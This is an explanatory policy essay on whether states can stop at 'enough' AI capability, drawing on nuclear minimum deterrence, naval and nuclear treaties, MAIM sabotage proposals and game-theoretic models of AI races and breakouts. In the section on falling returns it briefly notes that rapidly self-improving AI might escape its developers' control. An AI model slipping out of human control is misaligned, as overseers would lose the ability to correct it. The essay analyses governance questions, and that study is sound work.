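China has followed minimum deterrence for longer than any other major power. It tested its first bomb in 1964, kept roughly 200 warheads for decades and normally stored them apart from its missiles. Its government still says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires. But the arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China has also built three large fields of missile silos and is developing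 an early-warning system that might let it launch before an attack arrives.

This growth doesn't by itself prove that China has given up on minimum deterrence. Suppose its planners once expected half of 200 warheads to survive and 90% of those to get through, which means 90 would arrive. If they now think that American accuracy and missile defence have halved both shares, they need 800 warheads for the same result. They have some reason to worry about defences, since the United States is planning Golden Dome, a system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. But China may also want a larger arsenal for status, or to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan. A rival that counts only silos and warheads can't tell which explanation is right, and advocates of a larger American arsenal are already using the Chinese build-up to argue for more deployments. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear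 weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile.

India published a draft doctrine of "credible minimum deterrence" in 1999 and adopted a revised version in 2003. Under the doctrine, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except that it may use them in response to a biological or chemical attack. The doctrine doesn't say how many warheads India needs. India increasingly designs its longer-range missiles with China in mind, so the Chinese build-up can raise the number India thinks it needs, and India's response can do the same for Pakistan.

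Pakistan expanded the purpose of its nuclear weapons as well as its forces. After its 1998 tests, it spoke of minimum credible deterrence, aimed solely at India. In the early 2010s it moved to "full-spectrum deterrence", which includes deterring a limited invasion by India's larger conventional army, and it developed short-range nuclear missiles to use on the battlefield for that purpose. A state that gives its arsenal a new purpose needs weapons to serve it, even if its rival has built nothing new. The brief war of May 2025 probably gave Pakistan another reason to worry about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack, because India struck air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles.

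Kristensen and Korda's estimates show how these arsenals compare with those of Britain and France, which also claim to keep only what they need:

| State | Declared standard | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Minimum needed for national security | 620 | Growing quickly |
| France | Strict sufficiency | 290 | President ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Minimum credible deterrent | 225 | Raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021 |
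| India | Credible minimum deterrence | 190 | Growing slowly |
| Pakistan | Full-spectrum deterrence | 170 | Stable, but likely to grow |

The standards have probably kept these arsenals small but have not stopped them from growing. Each is still a fraction of the American stockpile of 3,700 warheads or the Russian one of 4,400. A government that promises to hold the minimum can always raise its estimate of what the minimum is, and no outsider can show that the new estimate is wrong.

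### American and Russian limits today

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, though both countries said they would keep to its limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than 50 years.

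Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but Donald Trump turned him down. The State Department's Thomas DiNanno said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" given China's build-up, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller, and it wants the United States and Russia to cut theirs first.

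At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but woefully insufficient, and notes that the same countries have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. A week later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said nobody had yet planned separate three-way consultations, according to the Russian agency Башинформ.

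### The Washington Naval Treaty

The clearest cap on military investment predates nuclear weapons. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large fleets of battleships. According to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, their governments feared that this would lead to another war, and voters wanted them to spend less. In February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, agreed to abandon most of the ships they had under construction and to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

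The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. That gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The limits were below the size of the existing fleets, so the navies had to scrap ships already afloat. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total scrapped at over 1.6 million tons of old and new ships, nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons the treaty let the five countries keep.

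The United States alone scrapped 11 unfinished battleships and battlecruisers and turned two more into aircraft carriers. Its naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to about $330 million in 1923. The treaty saved less than that difference, because some of the fall came from demobilisation after the war, but finishing and crewing those ships would have cost a great deal.

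The treaty also showed how competition moves to whatever a limit leaves out. It capped the size of each cruiser, destroyer and submarine at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard size for a large cruiser. By 1930 the five countries had laid down more than 40 cruisers of a new heavy type, most at or near the limit. The United States, Britain and Japan then agreed in London to cap the tonnage of smaller warships too, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. A cruiser was still much cheaper than a battleship, so the treaty reduced the race without ending it.

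Japan objected that the treaty's limit of 60% of American tonnage would leave it too weak to defend itself. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed roughly one and a half times the defender's strength. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would have 1.67 times Japan's strength under that limit, but only 1.43 times if Japan had 70% of the American tonnage. The United States and Britain made the limit easier to accept by promising not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific.

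By the 1930s nationalists in Japan regarded the ratio as an insult, and the navy officers who opposed it had become more powerful than those who supported it. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

### Why some limits lasted

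The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, and New START and the Washington treaty about 15 each. In each case, the parties initially believed they could still do what they most needed to do under the limit. The superpowers could retaliate, and Japan could probably defend its own waters. The Washington treaty failed after Japan stopped believing this, or began to want more than defence. By contrast, during three years without inspections, both sides said they were keeping to New START's limits, which suggests that neither had much use for more weapons.

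States sometimes give up little by keeping an arms limit, but not always. The United States shut down its one permitted ABM site in 1976, a few months after it opened, because the system was expensive and would not have worked well against a Soviet attack. The 1922 naval treaty, however, stopped work on battleships that governments were already paying to build. It helped that battleships were hard to build in secret, though whether inspectors could detect a breach has to be assessed separately for each technology.

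The limits also had to cover the weapons that states could most easily build instead. The main naval powers took eight years to extend their battleship limits to smaller warships. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 but didn't agree to deep cuts in long-range warheads until 1991, by which time they had deployed thousands more warheads.

Countries outside an agreement could undermine it even when its members complied. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 mainly because it wanted defences against states such as North Korea and Iran, and it let New START lapse partly because of China. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) discusses including China through a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each for the United States, Russia and China. China would probably stay below 700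 even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it could accept the limit without giving anything up. The think tank warns that such an arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

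## Is there such a thing as enough AI?

If sufficiency worked for AI, a state could stop at some level of capability and stay safe even if its rival carried on. It wouldn't need a treaty. Four conditions would have to hold:

- Extra capability brings falling strategic returns, so each gain adds less to a state's power than the one before.
- A rival's gains do not cancel the state's own security.
- The state can recognise the sufficient level.
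- Reaching that level does not itself push capability higher.

Nuclear arsenals come fairly close to having a point at which a state has enough. Each extra warhead adds less damage than the last, and warheads cannot be used to design better ones. However, a rival's improvements can still threaten a state's ability to retaliate.

### Does extra capability bring falling returns?

For many jobs, the task limits how much skill is useful. Once an AI can translate a contract without errors, a more capable one can only do it faster or more cheaply.

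Power over other states may also have a limit, because of nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this case to 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet the richer countries can hardly force Russia or North Korea to give way on the issues they care about most. A state with much better AI would face the same limit as long as its rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

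Others expect a large enough lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate every other state. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any particular weapon than about speed. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, so the returns to greater AI capability would rise steeply.

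Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. If AI capability advanced in numbered levels, a leader at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. The leader would need a very large lead, and rivals can catch up by stealing or distilling models. Military strength also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture however good the software is.

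They also argue that returns can turn negative, because a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and rapid self-improvement makes it more likely to lose control. This gives a government a reason to stop whatever its rival does, but only if it doubts that its own engineers can keep the system under control.

### Can a rival's AI cancel a state's security?

In cybersecurity, how capable a defender's AI needs to be depends on the AI that attackers have. Defences that withstand last year's models may fail against this year's, because a better model finds flaws that the older one missed. This holds whether AI ends up helping attackers or defenders more, which nobody knows yet.

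Nuclear retaliation is a harder case. A rival could prevent it by destroying the weapons before launch, cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because radar barely penetrates seawater and the ocean distorts and drowns out sound. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that satellite radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and that lasers can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. Winter-Levy expects navies to respond with jamming and with decoys that play recordings of submarines, and cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

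The attacker would have to destroy all the submarines at once, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying all ten is only 60% (0.95^10), and to be 99% sure it would need a 99.9% chance against each. This assumes the chances are independent, but a new detection method that worked on one submarine might work on the whole fleet.

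Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks. These are more exposed to AI, which can search satellite images far faster than human analysts. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require good AI. Netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster driving all add to what an attacker must search or bomb.

Cyberattacks on command networks are the most uncertain threat. They might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed, but an attacker can't rehearse against the real network without risking discovery. Retaliation can also survive the loss of command. British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain the prime minister's orders in case an attack has destroyed the government.

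Cost has always held back missile defence. In Pimpale's example, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, a shield would become affordable. Together with better tracking, the shield might make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s.

That example needs a hundredfold saving, but Pimpale forecasts about tenfold, which would only make the two prices equal. Even tenfold looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration are roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks parts can become much cheaper too. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars'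 worth of components.

The saving also has to be one-sided to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate. If AI cut both sides' costs tenfold, a $1 million interceptor would face a $100,000 missile, and the old cost ratio would return. A cap that kept rivals level would therefore protect their ability to retaliate, even if it allowed quite capable AI. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would accept such a treaty, since only the trailing state would gain security from it.

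A disarming strike doesn't have to be certain to be tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out when striking first is better than waiting, in a model where waiting keeps the peace and scores zero. The prize V must exceed

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of striking. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, then for a strike to be worthwhile the prize must exceed 1,020 when π is 50%, 122 when it is 90% and about 20 when it is 99%. AI that raised π from 50% to 90% would greatly weaken deterrence without making a strike safe.

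Strategists disagree about how much this matters. Most academics think the prospect of losing even a few cities would deter any leader. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In either case, a president would have to trust an estimate of π that nobody could test.

The ability to retaliate seems secure at present. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to strike back, despite recent damage to its forces and growing American defences. The main danger is that AI-driven advances could outpace countermeasures. The first of America's new Columbia-class submarines takes 11 years to build, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes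 undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, giving navies by 2040 the sensors they would otherwise have expected around 2130. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that forces that take decades to replace may be unable to stay ahead of such progress.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. They expect some of that progress to be invisible to rivals, because a state could get much better at analysing the data it already collects without building anything they could see.

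### Could a state recognise the sufficient level?

A state can decide how much AI is enough by what it needs the AI to do, as nuclear planners did with their weapons. It might ask whether its submarines can still hide, its launch orders still get through and its power grid still withstand attack. These are much better questions than whether its models have the highest benchmark scores. But a state can test its defences only against the AI it has, so if a rival is ahead, those defences may pass every test and still be vulnerable.

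It would therefore have to monitor the rival's progress, which is difficult. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which arriving a week early brings supremacy, so the size of the gap matters. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to that gap, because a new algorithm can matter as much and is harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government can also mistake a large cloud-computing project for a sprint to superintelligence.

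The most recognisable limit is one on self-improvement. Hendrycks and Khoja would set it at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Delaney considers even this line fuzzy. Companies are approaching it gradually, and AI already writes most of their code. A rival would struggle to tell from outside when human researchers no longer made a difference.

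### Does reaching the level push capability higher?

AI differs most from nuclear weapons here. Suppose AI speeds up research tenfold once it reaches a certain level, and one state reaches that level six months before its rival. In those six months, it can make as much progress as would previously have taken five years. It may turn a small lead into a large one just by using the models it already has.

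The speed-up might be much smaller. Experiments need chips and time no matter how clever the researcher is, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the strength of this effect as an open question, and note that better algorithms might keep research accelerating even if extra compute and data brought diminishing returns.

A finished model doesn't improve itself unless somebody gives it the computing power and permission to do research. States could therefore stop at a chosen level of capability, but only if they also restricted the use of AI in AI research. Otherwise, the models a government considered sufficient would help develop more capable ones, which would make the chosen level obsolete.

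### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The closest AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They would start with espionage and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. This threat is meant to deter states from making the attempt.

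The proposal partly describes what states will do anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets, because they need huge data centres, their security is lax and their chips come from a fragile supply chain. To make the standoff more stable, they want states to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, allow some verification and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. The original paper also recommended building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

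Minimum deterrence lets a state largely ignore its rival's build-up, but MAIM does not. Under MAIM, a state attacks first, while the rival's project is still unfinished, so it has to keep watching that project. No level of its own AI is enough to let it stop watching. It needs enough capacity for sabotage, which even a state far behind in AI may have. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it, though states could deliberately increase both abilities.

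One criticism is that the threat of sabotage may not deter states. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, noted that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a state might as well continue, since it has some chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against escalating attacks is expensive and would slow it down. They add that a state that continued under attack would reveal its intentions, which would justify stronger measures. This answers the criticism only if rivals are prepared to do more than sabotage the project.

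Rivals might also act too late or by mistake. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that this kind of deterrence assumes there is a level of progress that states can detect and interrupt in time. Its author, David Abecassis, argues that AI-driven research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines, noting that nobody knows precisely how large a cyberattack would provoke American nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tried to find out. Ambiguity may discourage an extreme act, but it is less useful against gradual progress, where each step looks much like the last.

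The most serious danger is war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI companies to get better at resisting hackers, possibly with the help of their own models. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a worried state would have only missiles left. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether a race or a deterrence regime is more likely to end in nuclear war. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Its proponents also intend it to last only some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

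For a scenario in which the United States leads in AI, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then resort to serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it would slow AI by at least six months. These are one analyst's guesses, but on these odds MAIM can't be relied on to stop a race.

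### Cooperation and resilience instead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, possibly supplemented by carefully limited deterrence. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, in which racing alone scores 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and being left behind 0. They lower racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not be decisive, and joint racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. With these scores, a state that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing.

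The scores are only meant to show an order of preference, but the conclusion depends on a tie between racing alone and joint restraint. If racing alone were worth slightly more, the prisoner's dilemma would return. Verification and enforcement are therefore very important to their case, because penalties such as severe sanctions could push the value of racing alone below 3. They also recommend cooperation that needs no cap, such as joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse.

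RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that depends less on what rivals do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This is closer to minimum deterrence than MAIM is, because it resembles hiding missiles in submarines so that some survive an attack. But the defences would have to keep improving as rivals' AI improved, so resilience can make a lead less dangerous but doesn't set a level of AI capability at which a state can stop.

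### Which purposes have a sufficient level?

| Purpose | Is there a sufficient level? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Defined tasks, such as translation | Yes | The task sets the standard |
| Nuclear retaliation | Yes, while countermeasures keep up | A few surviving weapons are enough, and hiding them is often cheap |
| Cyber defence | No | The required level rises with the attacker's |
| A disarming strike or a full missile shield | No | The rival can add weapons, decoys and hiding places |
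| Winning customers | Mostly no | Buyers compare products with each other |
| AI research | No | Each gain can help produce the next |

A country can become much richer even if AI stops improving, because most of its businesses don't yet make full use of existing AI. It also doesn't have to match its rival's growth to be safe, as North Korea's independence shows. An analysis published by RAND suggests that a state that doesn't reach advanced AI first could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption. Relative position matters more for companies, because a company whose model was good enough last year can lose customers to a competitor with a better one.

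States therefore can't rely on sufficiency alone. A nuclear-armed state could fall somewhat behind in AI without losing its independence, so it has time, and a race is less necessary than its advocates claim. But it could not safely ignore a rival whose AI was improving itself, or one pulling far ahead in cyberattack or submarine detection. In those cases, a state can safely stop only if its rival stops too. Under a mutual cap, a state needs less capable AI than it would if it relied on sufficiency alone, because its AI has to be enough only against a rival held to the same limit, not against any possible opponent.

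## Would rivals keep to a cap?

Rivals will keep to a cap if each expects to lose by breaking it. Several researchers have built mathematical models of AI races. The models use numbers nobody has measured, but they show that the answer depends on how close the rivals are, what they know about each other, and how long one has to respond if the other cheats.

### Safety and information in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster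 that ruins everyone.

The teams also feel enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider losing as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases.

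With μ = 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race.

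The team with the highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, in a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A rival with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of victory by more.

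Luck also affects whether openness is more dangerous than secrecy. Two states that can see each other's capability may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In one example with strong enmity, openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when m was above about 6. Secrecy has dangers too, because a state may overestimate its rival. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force thought it was far behind. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four.

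Publishing capability scores could therefore make two close rivals race harder, unless each could also see that the other had stopped. Neither model lets the rivals agree to stop, but *Racing to Ruin* (2026) does let companies stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If they can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first.

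### How long can a leader stop before its rival catches up?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies an agreement between two countries, one of which is ahead in AI. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and models by publication, imitation or theft. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

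A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose both countries gain one point of capability a month and the leader is six points, or six months, ahead. Of the follower's monthly point, 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower doesn't catch up in six months. By then the gap is still 1.9 points, and the follower is gaining only 0.45 points a month, because diffusion now supplies 0.25 points instead of 0.8. It catches up after about 12 months. In general, the time is

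ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts (here 4), and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (here 0.133).

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI improves. In this model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Gan inferred this share by working out how much diffusion would reconcile two of the AI Futures Project's estimates, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. Under the simplified formula, the share would be 58% if the lag were eight months and 94% if it were four. The model explains how a six-month lead could give a leader a year, but it isn't independent evidence that such a lead would.

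### What would it take to deter a breakout?

Gan then asks when both countries would sign an agreement to pause and keep it. The danger is a breakout, a secret advance past the agreed limit. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint then gives each country 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and the other payoffs follow in the same way:

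| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both advance. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, and will want to because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it isn't. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping to the cap.

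That chance depends on the response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's breakout before it becomes decisive. For a breakout by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting. If the window halves, inspectors have to work twice as intensively to have the same chance of finding the breakout. Both countries pay for the monitoring, and each gains 1.5 from mutual restraint instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0). They can cooperate only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs neither of them more than it gains:

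k × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5

Here k is the cost of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27, and w is the response window in months. The figure 0.383 comes from the 32% chance of discovery. The condition holds as long as w is at least 6.89 months.

Even then, a breakout would have a 68% chance of not being discovered in time. The agreement deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan does, but one determined to cheat might well succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

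### Why an agreement could run out of time

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts later has more compute and covers the same gap faster, which leaves less time to respond even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

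| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain from restraint | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

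If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last at least until month 31.8. The pause in Gan's example is due to end at month 36, so a breakout begun after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the leader restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. If the leader took two months to restart after discovering a breakout, the last workable date for cooperation would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

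The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and check that both did it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. If the assumed 10% risk under mutual restraint falls by the same proportion, the agreement becomes more valuable, cheating becomes less tempting, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, longer than any of these cases.

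A limit on compute would address the problem more directly. In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking. Such an agreement would be harder to justify to companies and governments that want more computing power for other purposes.

Rivals that are more alike have less time to cooperate. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Cooperation could not start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but could at half that cost. If the two countries began exactly level, whichever broke the agreement would immediately take the lead. An agreement could then work only if a small lead wasn't decisive. If a lead had to equal 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the agreement could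 last until month 12.4.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan took some inputs from the AI Futures Project and chose others, including the countries' values, the risks they perceive and the cost of monitoring. The month in which cooperation fails is therefore illustrative, and small changes to the inputs can shift it substantially. If the leader would get 55% of the control in an open race rather than 50%, the follower has less to gain from restraint, and cooperation fails in month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

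Cooperation can fail when a race seems too dangerous or not dangerous enough. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI development is far riskier than in Gan's table of payoffs, and a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to do so isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation can work between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, cooperation fails almost immediately because restraint is worth less.

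A government that saw no danger would be even harder to satisfy. If all the catastrophe risks in the example were zero, it would gain only 0.6 from restraint, the amount it saved on development, while a successful breakout would be worth much more. At the baseline monitoring cost, it would need a response window of about 54 months to accept the agreement and keep it.

A further assumption is that the follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen level. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats undetected from the first day of a 36-month pause still loses the race to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and the leader, which has far more research capacity, restarts on schedule and overtakes it. If only that race matters, the follower has little reason to cheat. If a temporary lead in, say, cyberattack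 is enough to do lasting damage, the response window matters as much as Gan supposes.

Even under favourable assumptions, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating, however good the agreement is. The mathematics shows that cooperation is possible on certain terms, but only if the rivals expect it of each other. Gan leaves out false alarms, which could start a race by mistake, and repeated renewals, which might make cooperation easier because a country that cheats today would lose future agreements.

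### How closely does China resemble the follower?

Gan's six-month lag fits the estimates for China, which range from about four months to a year. The split of the follower's progress between research and copying is more doubtful. In the model, the follower's own research is only what 1.7% of the leader's compute could produce. That looks low for China, whose companies have built models that match American ones by some measures, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). If copying supplied 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the follower would catch up with a halted leader in 7.6 months, and cooperation would fail after month 2.5.

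Nobody knows the true share, but American officials think copying matters. In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

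The United States also tries to slow China's own research by restricting its access to chips. In November it extended these restrictions with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

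In Gan's model, slowing diffusion helps more than slowing the growth of compute. Halving diffusion extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity extends it to only 13.3. These figures exclude cost and feasibility, but American companies may gain more time by protecting their models than their government would by tightening chip controls.

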